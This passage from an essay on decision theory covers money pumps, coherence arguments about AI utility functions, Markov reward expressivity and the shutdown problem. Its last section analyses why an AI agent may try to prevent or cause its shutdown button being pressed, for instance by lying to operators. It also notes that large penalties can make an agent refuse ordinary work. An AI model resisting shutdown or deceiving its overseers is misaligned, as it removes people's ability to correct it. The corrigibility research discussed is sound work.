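The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another way to act over time without satisfying independence. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even where she would choose otherwise had she not adopted it. If the mother is resolute and plans to toss the coin once and abide by the result, she doesn't reconsider after heads.

Gustafsson finds six versions of this proposal and rejects them all as replies to money pumps. If the agent follows the plan while preferring, all things considered, to depart from it, she acts against her own preferences. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she avoids the money pump only by giving up the preferences that exposed her to it. And if the plan makes her unable to deviate, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, she has an option that the original problem didn't contain.

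Another version counts loyalty to the plan as part of the outcome, so that "keeps her coffee and sticks to the plan" differs from "keeps her coffee". Gustafsson asks why anybody would later care about a plan that no longer serves its original purpose. Merely having adopted the plan gives her no reason to follow it. This seems right for most plans, but the mother doesn't need such loyalty. She would honour the toss because it was fair, even if she had never thought of it as a plan.

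Wlodek Rabinowicz takes a middle position in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He suggests that rationality applies to actions one at a time, not to a whole course of action. An agent who isn't resolute then has to rely on looking ahead to avoid exploitation.

### A money pump with a one-cent fee

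Hammond's axioms specify how an agent should behave across different decision trees. A money pump is meant to show what happens to her in a single tree if her preferences have the wrong structure. In the first published example, from 1955, a dean takes one bribe after another from a job candidate with cyclic preferences over three contracts.

Gustafsson gives a less corrupt example. A woman can have coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can tell three lumps from one, and prefers the sweeter cup. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Say she has a cup with one lump, and somebody offers her a series of swaps at a cent each:

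| Offer | She gives up | She gets | Her reason | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one lump | three lumps | it tastes sweeter | 1 cent |
| 2 | three lumps | two lumps | same taste, less sugar | 2 cents |
| 3 | two lumps | one lump | same taste, less sugar | 3 cents |

She now has the same kind of cup she started with and is three cents poorer. If she repeats these trades a thousand times, she loses $30.

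This pump works only if she doesn't look ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and three cents poorer. She would rather keep the three lumps, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with three lumps for a cent, which she prefers to what she started with.

She can still be exploited if the offers come in a different order. Gustafsson describes a pump, from his work with Rabinowicz, in which the exploiter first offers to go away for a cent. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her one-lump cup for a two-lump cup for free, and if she refuses that too, he will offer her three lumps. She reasons backwards from the last offer. She would accept three lumps, since she prefers them to one. Refusing two lumps would therefore leave her with three, and she prefers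 two, so she would accept two. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with two lumps. She prefers one lump and a cent less, so she pays, even though she could have kept her cup for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson lists what this argument needs:

- If she prefers one item to another, she would still prefer it at some small cost.
- She predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least at points she can reach without having already acted irrationally.
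- Only the parts of the tree she can still reach bear on her choice (separability).
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- Somebody could actually set up this series of offers.
- If some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. It doesn't matter how unlikely she is to meet an exploiter.

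The fee can be any loss the agent cares about, not just money. Gustafsson says that losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it.

He builds similar pumps against incomplete preferences and against violations of independence. The one for independence resembles Hammond's two-stage tree, and we can apply it to Allais's lotteries. Q2 is an 11% chance of L, the lottery that pays 500 million francs with a probability of 10/11, and P2 is an 11% chance of 100 million. Suppose an agent holds Q2 and prefers it to P2, but would rather have 100 million for certain than L. If the draw gives the agent L, the exploiter will offer to swap it for 100 million, unless the agent pays him a centime beforehand not to make the offer. The agent knows that he would accept the swap, which would turn his Q2 into P2. So he pays the centime, though he could have kept Q2 for free by refusing both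 offers.

### Whether the item is the same after the trades

After three swaps, the coffee drinker has the same cup and three cents less, so she seems worse off if we compare only the beginning and the end. But the trajectories "one lump, never swapped" and "one lump after three swaps, three cents poorer" also differ in the swaps themselves. To call her worse off, we have to assume that those swaps are worth nothing to her.

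For some people they are worth something. Say Dora doesn't care how much sugar she gets but enjoys swapping, and each swap is worth two cents to her. After three swaps she has paid three cents for six cents' worth of enjoyment. She is in the position of someone who pays for a ride on a merry-go-round and gets off where she got on. She has no cycle in her preferences either, since she ranks trajectories by the number of swaps and the money left over. (If she enjoyed swapping without feeling any pleasure, because she thought it a good thing to do, the sums would be the same.)

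The coffee drinker can't defend herself by claiming to be like Dora, because the two behave differently. Dora would pay a cent to swap her cup for an identical one, and would also pay to go round the cycle backwards, from one lump to two, then three, then one. The coffee drinker would refuse both, because she gains nothing from an identical cup and each backwards swap would give her a cup she likes less. She cares about the coffee, not the swapping, so by her own standards she has lost three cents, and the money pump is still an objection to her preferences.

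Regret gives the Allais agent a better excuse. With the utilities used earlier, nothing is worth 0, 100 million is worth 1, 500 million is worth 1.5, and regret at having turned down a certain fortune costs 5. If he refuses the exploiter's first offer, he will face a choice between L and a certain 100 million whenever the draw gives him L. Keeping L and losing would then mean regret. Ignoring the centime, his three plans are worth:

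- pay the centime and keep Q2: 0.10 · 1.5 = 0.15
- refuse, then accept the 100 million if offered: 0.11 · 1 = 0.11
- refuse, then keep L: 0.10 · 1.5 − 0.01 · 5 = 0.10

The exploiter counts the last plan as "keeping Q2 for free", but it is the worst of the three for this agent. The agent pays a centime to avoid a choice that would spoil the lottery for him, and he does avoid it.

The coffee drinker has an easier way out of the pump that starts with the fee, and it ought to worry us more. She could say that she prefers two lumps to "one lump, less a cent, when I could have kept it for free", and so refuse to pay. Unrestricted redescription would excuse anyone, so Gustafsson limits it with a test close to Broome's. His test counts two outcomes as the same if and only if we are rationally required to be indifferent between them. Unlike Broome's, it distinguishes two outcomes that we are rationally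 required not to rank, even as equal.

Gustafsson then argues that nobody may rationally care, for its own sake, about being money-pumped. Given her preferences, the coffee drinker can predict that she won't keep her one-lump cup for free, so she should regard that possibility as already lost. This is less obvious than it may seem, since people often resent being made fools of even when it costs them almost nothing, and it isn't clear why that concern should be less reasonable than a concern for fairness. Gustafsson acknowledges that such limits on what people may rationally care about go beyond a purely formal decision theory.

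The same test applies to Maurice. His preference between mountaineering and "home when Rome was the alternative" seemed untestable, because he can never face that choice. But if cowardice is what he may reasonably care about, Gustafsson treats this option as the same as "home, without being a coward", and thinks somebody could offer Maurice a choice between that and mountaineering. If Maurice's preferences still run in a circle under this description, an exploiter can money-pump him.

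Gustafsson's limits don't lead to outcome-only utility. They rule out caring intrinsically about a past plan or about being exploited, but he allows the mother to care about fairness, and his argument gives Ana no reason to stop caring about honesty. To use a pump against Ana, we would have to add that reason requires her to be indifferent between a piano bought honestly and one bought with a lie. Ana disputes that claim, and the pump doesn't support it.

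### What the axioms still require

An agent whose preferences range over trajectories must still have consistent preferences over lotteries on them. If Ana prefers an honest purchase to a dishonest one, and a dishonest one to no piano, she must also prefer an honest purchase to no piano. If she prefers an honest purchase to a dishonest one, she must also prefer a coin flip between an honest purchase and no piano to a coin flip between a dishonest purchase and no piano.

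Suppose she had the opposite preference about the gambles, and held the one with the lie. An exploiter could then demand a penny to leave her with it. If she refused, he would offer her the honest purchase if the sale went ahead. She would foresee that she would accept, which would give her the gamble she likes less, so she would pay the penny. She can't answer the charge of inconsistency by pointing to the lie, because the description already includes it. She would need to care about some further difference, as the regretful Allais agent does.

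If she does satisfy the axioms, she gets one of the advantages that Hammond claimed for ignoring process. For a plan that begins with a coin toss,

EU(plan) = P(heads) · EU(rest of the plan after heads) + P(tails) · EU(rest of the plan after tails),

where each utility already takes account of what happened before. Whatever maximises the total also maximises the part after heads and the part after tails, so she has no reason to abandon her plan when the coin lands. This requires only that the utility of a trajectory depends on what happens along it, and not on what she would have done had the coin landed the other way. The mother meets this condition if what she cares about is honouring the rule she announced. She doesn't meet it if she values the loser's lost chance as such, as in Bradley and Stefánsson's model.

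Many people with strong views about process will reject continuity, and Gustafsson's argument for it is only close to a money pump. The stricter Ana, who would rather go without the piano than run any risk of lying, would pay some fixed sum, say £10, to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a lie from an otherwise honest purchase. An exploiter who sells her that certainty almost always gets £10 for nothing. Gustafsson finds this a compelling sign of irrationality, though less compelling than an ordinary money pump, and he allows that infinite differences in preference may justify such behaviour. Ana could also reply that the £10 bought her what she wanted, certainty that she would not lie.

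Money pumps also become harder to set up as trajectories unfold. An exploiter can swap one cup of coffee for another at any time, but once Ana has lied to her neighbour, nobody can sell her a trajectory in which she didn't. If she has cyclic preferences over three trajectories, the exploiter has to make his offers while all three are still open to her. If the trajectories differ in what she has already done, he can't make that series of offers.

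## Utility functions over trajectories and over states

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue about which preferences are rational. Some AI risk researchers use money pumps to predict what preferences a very capable system will have. They reason that a competent agent avoids needless losses, so they expect it not to have preferences that lead to such losses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these risks, makes this case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the explanatory website Arbital. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* has an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a passenger prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis between them. The general claim is that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent set of preferences is following a dominated strategy,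 meaning that another strategy would never do worse for it and would sometimes do better. Yudkowsky adds that any process strong enough to produce a very capable agent should also remove losses obvious to humans, so we should expect such an agent to look to us like an expected utility maximiser. This worries people because an agent that maximises even a slightly wrong utility function over the state of the world could do a great deal of damage.

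In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems people cite for the general claim states it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, implies that an agent who violates the axioms has no utility function of the right kind, but not that she will lose anything. Showing that she will requires a money pump and the further assumptions on Gustafsson's list.

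Even with those assumptions, the taxi passenger loses nothing by her own standards if she enjoys the rides, as Dora enjoyed swapping cups of coffee.

### A utility function for every policy

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah generalised this point. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every history, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For any policy π, let

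U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up these numbers over all the steps. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, and no agent can get more than that. So whatever an agent does, there is some utility function that it maximises, much as Dreier had already noted about human choices.

Shah's main example is a robot that just twitches. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch it actually makes, but it isn't trying to twitch for as long as possible and wouldn't protect its power supply to keep twitching. Shah concluded that a very capable agent will look like an expected utility maximiser, but that we can't infer anything about what it will do from this alone. He still expected people to build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful and not because of a theorem.

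A commenter who co-wrote an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that the formula needs a correction. Once the agent departs from π, its utility must stay at 0. To see why, suppose a machine can run for at most two steps. Its policy is to switch itself off at the first step and to beep at the second if it is still on.

| What the machine does | Shah's formula | With the correction |
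|---|---|---|
| switches off at once | 1 | 1 |
| stays on, then beeps | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| stays on, then does nothing | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Under Shah's formula, staying on and beeping is as good as switching off. If the machine could run for a third step, it could disobey once, beep twice and score 2, which is more than it would score by following the policy it is supposed to follow. With the correction, only switching off scores anything. Shah replied that he had assumed trajectories never end early. If they all have the same finite length, his formula works without the correction, since the agent can't make up for a lost point.

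The corrected formula has a smaller flaw. A machine that has stayed on no longer has any reason to beep, although its policy is to do so. We can avoid both problems by giving nothing for obedience and subtracting 1 for each departure from π. Switching off then scores 0, staying on and beeping scores −1, and staying on and doing nothing scores −2. Following π is now the best course after every history, however long the trajectory, so Shah's conclusion still holds.

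No version of the formula can make a randomising policy the only optimal one, because an average can't exceed all of the values that go into it, as with the mother's coin toss. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

### Resources, simplicity and snapshots

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that Shah's utility function is trivial because it ignores resources. A coherence argument starts with something the agent can waste, such as money or energy, and measures losses in it. Wentworth would expect such an argument to yield a prediction even about a bacterium swimming in search of food. A bacterium that burns more energy than it needs to reach the same food is wasteful, however much the food is worth to it. Real bacteria might turn out to be wasteful, so the prediction that they aren't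 could be false.

Shah largely agreed, but pointed out that we have to assume we know what counts as a resource, that the agent doesn't care in itself how it uses the resource, and that it does care about something the resource can affect. These assumptions are easy to accept for a bacterium and its energy, but for the taxi passenger we have to assume that she doesn't value the rides. Wentworth's reply therefore gives coherence arguments some content, but by assuming that the agent is indifferent to part of the process, which is the point in dispute.

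Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) explicitly makes a similar assumption. The agent moves through a series of states, each action has only one possible result, and only the state at the final time has any value. If all the final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so we have to exclude that case to learn anything. But suppose the agent can reach either X or Y from two different starting points, and ends in X from one and in Y from the other. No strict ranking of X and Y fits this behaviour, so we could detect the inconsistency. A commenter objected that the paper assumes utilities over outcomes from the start, and asked why we should expect a superintelligence to come from this restricted class of agents.

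Another way to exclude the twitching robot is to allow only utility functions that help us predict behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the robot, and one that models the whole world and searches for the highest-utility action would be longer and no more accurate. But asking which move would win helps a lot in predicting a chess program.

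Shah answered that many people best predict what their laptops will do by thinking of them as having goals, and that nobody concludes from this that laptops will take over the world. He also thought the proposal was compatible with his own view, since it bases the argument for risk on goal-directedness rather than on the axioms.

A preference for simple utility functions doesn't favour outcome-only utility either. "Subtract 0.2 for every lie" is about as short as "add 1 for a piano", so Ana's utility function counts as simple. Requiring simplicity rules out functions that merely list what an agent happened to do, but it leaves most of the process-dependent preferences that people have.

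In 2019 Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, asked what counts as an outcome in a coherence argument. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at a single moment, the taxi passenger is incoherent, but snapshots can't capture some reasonable goals. An author may want somebody to read her book every year for a thousand years, and a snapshot may not show whether this has happened, because records can be lost or forged. Someone else may want to play a whole song, not just play the last note while falsely believing she has played the rest. If outcomes are trajectories, they can capture these goals, but then no observed behaviour is incoherent, because the agent completes only one trajectory and we can always say that it liked that one best.

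Ngo's main point is that no coherence theorem requires us to use snapshots, so the case for them must rest on something else, perhaps facts about how people train AI systems. Snapshots don't quite provide a test of coherence either, because an agent never returns to exactly the same state. After her third taxi ride, the passenger is older, remembers the trip and may be sunburnt. To count her as back in the same state, we have to decide that these differences don't matter to her.

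One critic replied that we obviously don't expect a superintelligent system to be as foolish as the taxi passenger, whether or not we can formalise this. Ngo answered that such behaviour is foolish only if the system has the kind of goal we are assuming. Yudkowsky seems to accept part of this, since he allows in his essay that an agent may prefer particular apples to others. But his argument then applies only once we settle which differences the agent cares about.

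### Three classes of utility function

We can make this dispute more precise by writing a trajectory as t = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ), where each s is a state and each a is the action that the agent takes in it. There are then three classes of utility function to compare:

1. A function of the last state: U(t) = v(sₙ).
2. A sum of Markov rewards: U(t) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).
3. Any function of the trajectory: U(t) can be any number at all.

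Utility functions that depend only on the last state are outcome-only. Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many models also multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less. If the policy depends on what happened earlier, Shah's construction requires the third class, functions of the whole trajectory.

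If every action has a certain result, we can rewrite any function of the last state as a sum of Markov rewards. We let the reward at each step be the change in v, and the intermediate values cancel:

v(sₙ) = v(s₀) + [v(s₁) − v(s₀)] + [v(s₂) − v(s₁)] + … + [v(sₙ) − v(sₙ₋₁)]

The initial value v(s₀) is the same for every trajectory from a given starting point, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Sums of Markov rewards can also represent many preferences about process. For example, we can give Ana a reward of 1 for getting the piano and −0.2 for telling a lie. This produces the earlier utilities of 1 for the honest purchase and 0.8 for the dishonest one. We can represent the polite guest's preferences too, because his reward for taking a slice can depend on what is on the plate.

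But some preferences can't be represented this way. Suppose Ana now has her piano and is playing for a friend. She first announces one of two pieces, L or R, and then plays one of them. Our description of the states doesn't record her choices, so the state is "about to play" after either announcement and "finished" after either piece. LR means announcing L and playing R. Ana prefers to play what she announced, so she ranks LL and RR above LR and RL.

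All four trajectories end in the same state, so no function of the last state can represent this preference. A sum of Markov rewards can't represent it either. Let r₁ be the reward for an announcement and r₂ the reward for playing a piece. Then

U(LL) + U(RR) = r₁(L) + r₂(L) + r₁(R) + r₂(R)

U(LR) + U(RL) = r₁(L) + r₂(R) + r₁(R) + r₂(L)

The two sums contain the same four numbers, so they are equal. But if LL and RR are each better than both LR and RL, the first sum has to be larger. Discounting the second reward doesn't remove the contradiction, since it changes r₂ in the same way in both sums.

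Ana's preference is not irrational. If we give LL and RR a utility of 1 and the other two 0, and she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, she satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The additive form adds a further restriction: the value of playing L can't depend on what she announced, because our description of the state leaves out her announcement.

### What the state records

The obvious remedy is to record the announcement. We replace "about to play" with two states, "about to play, having announced L" and "about to play, having announced R". Ana then gets a reward of 1 for playing L in the first of these states or R in the second, and 0 otherwise. If we also let the final state record whether she played what she had announced, a function of the last state is enough:

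| What the states record | Smallest class that contains Ana's preference |
|---|---|
| neither the announcement nor the piece | any function of the trajectory |
| the announcement, until she plays | sums of Markov rewards |
| the announcement, and finally whether she kept to it | functions of the last state |

Adding information to the state in this way is called state augmentation, and it always works if we add enough. Suppose the state at each step records the whole history h up to that point, and give every partial history a utility u as well. As Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out, we can then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds:

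r(step; h) = u(h followed by the step) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete trajectory, apart from a constant. If we give each of Ana's announcements a utility of 0.5, she gets 0.5 for announcing a piece, then another 0.5 if she plays it or −0.5 if she plays the other one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same cancellation to split a learned reward for a whole sequence into rewards for its steps.

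An agent that cares about how outcomes come about has to remember some of its past. With two options at each step, there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps. Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on all of its past. Usually the agent needs to remember far less. Ana only has to remember one announcement, and the mother only has to remember how the coin landed.

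Whether a utility function is outcome-only therefore depends on how states are described. Ana's preference moves from the largest class to the smallest when the description changes, even though she still wants the same thing. Ngo mentions an extreme case in a footnote. If the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the universe at one moment determines everything that happened before it. Every function of the trajectory is then also a function of the last state, so all agents have outcome-only utility. Ngo sets this case aside because our expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such fine physical detail. At the other extreme, if a state includes only how much money the agent has, very few people have outcome-only utility.

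Anyone who predicts that an agent will care only about outcomes has to say which features of the world count as the outcome before seeing how the agent behaves. Otherwise they can explain away any counterexample by adding features to the outcome, as Sen's critics did with politeness.

Recording the past in a model also differs from recording it in the world. In the model, "having announced L" is true only if Ana did announce L, but a physical record, such as a diary or an agent's memory, can be wrong. An agent that values having a diary that shows it kept its word can get what it wants by forging an entry, but forgery doesn't help an agent that values keeping its word. If the diary is the state's only record of the past, only the first agent has outcome-only utility.

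### When preferences reduce to Markov reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning came to these questions through the reward hypothesis, associated with Richard Sutton. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis for Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions. It considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of some fixed length. For each kind, it proves that in some environment there is a task that no Markov reward can express. Its example for trajectories is Ana's case with the labels swapped, so that the good trajectories are those where the two moves differ.

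(In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result for sets of policies informally, as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong. If there is only one action, there is only one policy, and any reward makes it optimal.)

Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever that is. Under a Markov reward, the best actions in a cell don't depend on how the agent got there. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal from every cell, then left and up are both optimal in every cell, so any path that mixes them is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives an exact condition. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can define it by listing the permitted actions in each state separately.

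Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For each setting, they ran it on 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This suggests that the failures aren't confined to contrived examples, though designers don't choose their tasks at random.

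Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions on preferences. They start with preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories. If these satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function on histories and we can construct rewards from it as before, but the rewards may depend on the whole past. For Markov rewards, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if we can write the utility of a step e followed by a history h as

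u(e, h) = r(e) + γ(e) · u(h),

where γ(e) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. When γ(e) = 1, the fifth axiom makes the agent indifferent between two coin tosses. One is between "e, then h₁" and "h₂", and the other is between "h₁" and "e, then h₂". The agent has to go through e with the same probability either way, and it doesn't mind which history comes after it.

Ana violates this axiom. Let u(L) and u(R) be the utilities of playing each piece without any announcement. The formula implies that

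u(LL) − u(LR) = γ(announce L) · [u(L) − u(R)]

u(RL) − u(RR) = γ(announce R) · [u(L) − u(R)]

Ana needs the first line to be positive and the second to be negative. But neither discount can be negative, so the two lines can't have opposite signs.

Bowling and colleagues also show that, given the other four axioms, the fifth amounts to memorylessness if γ is allowed to be larger than 1. An agent is memoryless if it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers "e, then A" to "e, then B", for every step e. Memorylessness resembles independence, except that it concerns what did happen rather than what might have happened instead. It looks much less plausible than independence as a requirement of reason, because it would forbid Ana to care about what she announced whenever the description of the state leaves it out. It is harmless as a modelling assumption if the state records everything in the past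 that matters to the agent.

Abel and Ho suggest thinking of rewards as a notation for a set of preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences. On this view, Ana's case shows a limit of one notation, Markov rewards on a particular list of states, and is not an objection to her goal.

For goals that concern a total, the only history the state needs to record is a running total. Suppose a hiker wants to walk between 8 and 10 kilometres in a day. Whether another 3 kilometres would be good depends on how far she has already walked, but not on the order of her walks. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents whose state includes such a running total, called a stock.

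*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on a variable carried forward from the past and updated at every step. One axiom requires consistency. If two plans begin the same way, and the first will be at least as good as the second whatever happens next, given the updated variable, then the first is at least as good now. Ana can satisfy this condition if the variable is the piece she announced, so she can care about the past and still carry out her plans.

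Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, keep memorylessness but drop continuity. Their rewards are lists of numbers, and the agent compares the first numbers and looks at later ones only to break ties. This suits the stricter Ana, who accepts no risk of lying. We can give the honest purchase a utility of (0, 1), no piano (0, 0), and the piano bought with a lie (−1, 1). A gamble with a 1% chance of the lie and a 99% chance of the honest purchase is worth (−0.01, 1), which is worse than no piano because −0.01 is less than 0.

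Shakerinava and colleagues have AI safety in mind, where a designer might want an agent to put avoiding some disaster before everything else. Such an agent would have the same problem with tiny risks as the stricter Ana.

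## Shutdown and the premise that button manipulation does not matter in itself

Switching a machine off is one of the simplest ways to stop it doing harm, but a capable agent with a goal may have a reason to prevent this because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators when they try to correct it, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press, and showed that such a function is hard to find.

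In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Game-playing programs like DeepMind's MuZero are easy to shut down, because they don't know they can be switched off and couldn't do anything about it. The problem arises for agents that know about the button and can affect what happens to it.

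### Six premises and what follows from them

Thornley's agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. These actions change only the probability of pressing. Suppose this is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent the pressing, and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. If the agent values what follows at 10 when nobody presses the button and at 2 when somebody does, the expected utilities are:

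- leave: 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 10 = 6
- prevent: 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.2
- cause: 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 10 = 2.8

Interfering to prevent the pressing gains the agent 3.2. If we swapped the two values, trying to cause the pressing would be best.

This calculation assumes an expected utility maximiser, but Thornley reaches the same conclusion from six premises that include neither completeness nor continuity:

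1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would get or choose at the next step, and uses this to work out which lottery each present action amounts to.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it left the button alone, tried to prevent the pressing or tried to cause it.
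4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prizes, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
5. Transitivity.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Write U for what follows if nobody presses the button and P for what follows if somebody does, and suppose the agent prefers U to P. With the probabilities above, the proof runs as follows:

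1. U after leaving the button alone and U after interfering contain the same later events, and differ only in what the agent did to the button. By premises 3 and 4, the agent is indifferent between them. The same holds for the two versions of P.
2. By Better Chances, the agent prefers a 90% chance of U to a 50% chance of U, with P otherwise, if it left the button alone in both cases.
3. By step 1 and premise 4, it is indifferent between the 90% gamble after leaving the button alone and the 90% gamble after interfering.
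4. By transitivity, it prefers the 90% gamble after interfering to the 50% gamble after leaving the button alone. By Backward Induction, these gambles are what the two actions amount to, so it interferes.

Given Premise 1, we can describe the agent's preferences throughout without specifying which other actions are available. If the agent prefers P to U, the same steps imply that it will try to get people to press the button.

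The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference between U and P. Thornley uses a second theorem to argue that useful agents will seldom lack one. Take an agent that discovers facts, and prefers more facts to fewer both in short trajectories, which end in an early shutdown, and in long ones. If it can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either case, there are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. An agent with complete and transitive preferences can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. (Thornley's own proposal is to give up completeness and have the agent compare only trajectories of the same length.)

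### The premise about manipulation

Thornley's lotteries are over whole trajectories, including the agent's past actions, so the agent may care about how it gets what it wants. Two of the premises still exclude some of the preferences about process discussed earlier. The polite guest violates Option Set Independence, and the mother violates premise 4 because she is indifferent about which child gets the treat but prefers to divide the chances between them. Both would satisfy these premises if we described their outcomes more fully. A fuller description doesn't help with premise 3, because the trajectories already include what the agent did to the button, and the premise requires the agent not to care about that. Premise 3 has the same form as Broome's requirement of indifference, although Thornley doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

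Any agent with outcome-only utility satisfies premise 3, because two trajectories that differ only in an action end in the same state and so have the same value. An agent without outcome-only utility can also satisfy the premise, since it could care about fairness or promises elsewhere and still be indifferent to what it does to the button. But a concern for process can violate the premise even if it isn't specifically about buttons. For example, an agent that shares Ana's dislike of lying isn't indifferent to preventing the button press if it does so by lying to its operators.

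The result also depends on what the states include. Thornley allows only two possible next states, one where somebody has pressed the button and one where nobody has. If the next state also included a log of what the agent had done, there would be six possible next states, and an agent could care about the log without violating premise 3. As with the diary, though, a forged log would satisfy such an agent.

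In *Consequentialism and corrigibility* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a general case for building agents that care about more than future states. He suggests an agent that scores each plan on how many paperclips there will ultimately be and on how well the plan fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores. The second score depends on the whole trajectory. If an agent overpowered people now and handed power back later, they would be in control at the end but would not have remained in control. A plan for the agent to rewrite itself to escape human control would also get a bad second score. Byrnes thinks that an agent using both scores would be only modestly less powerful than one that cared only about the long-term future.

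A commenter pointed out that Soares and colleagues had already defined utility over complete histories, each consisting of an action, an observation and a second action, so the difficulties they found didn't come from a restriction to final states. Other commenters complained that Byrnes's proposal was too vague to test, and asked for a small mathematical example in which the idea of remaining in control works as he intends. Byrnes replied that he had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research was doomed, not to offer a working plan, and that he had since become somewhat more sceptical of it. He seems right that agents can have preferences of this kind, as people do, but whether they leave the button alone depends on how the two scores are combined.

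### How large a penalty has to be

Write g for the probability of pressing if the agent leaves the button alone and f for the probability if it interferes. Interfering then gains the agent (g − f)(U − P), where U and P now stand for the values. The simplest way to put process into the utility function is to subtract a penalty c from any trajectory in which the agent interferes. This deters it only if

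c > (g − f)(U − P).

With a penalty of 5, our agent leaves the button alone, since it would gain only 3.2 by interfering. But the penalty it takes to deter the agent rises with the stakes:

| Value if nobody presses | Leave | Interfere, before penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 51 | 90.2 | 39.2 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 900.2 | 399.2 |

Interfering with the button may also use time and computing power that the agent needs for its task. Thornley's third theorem suggests that we can't rely on this to deter the agent. A useful agent has to be fairly patient, so it should be willing to give up discovering 50 facts today in order to discover 101 tomorrow. Suppose it is indifferent between shutting down straight away and discovering nothing tomorrow before shutting down. Then it will also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from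 discovering 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up even more of today's facts to prevent shutdown.

A designer could instead keep every value the agent assigns to its task between −B and B. Interfering then never gains the agent more than 2B, so a single penalty above 2B is enough to deter deliberate interference. The agent still satisfies continuity and will accept a small risk of interfering for a large enough benefit. But a very large penalty can also make it refuse ordinary work. With a penalty of 2,000, a 1% chance of interfering by accident lowers expected utility by 20, so the agent will turn down any task that carries this risk and is worth less than 20.

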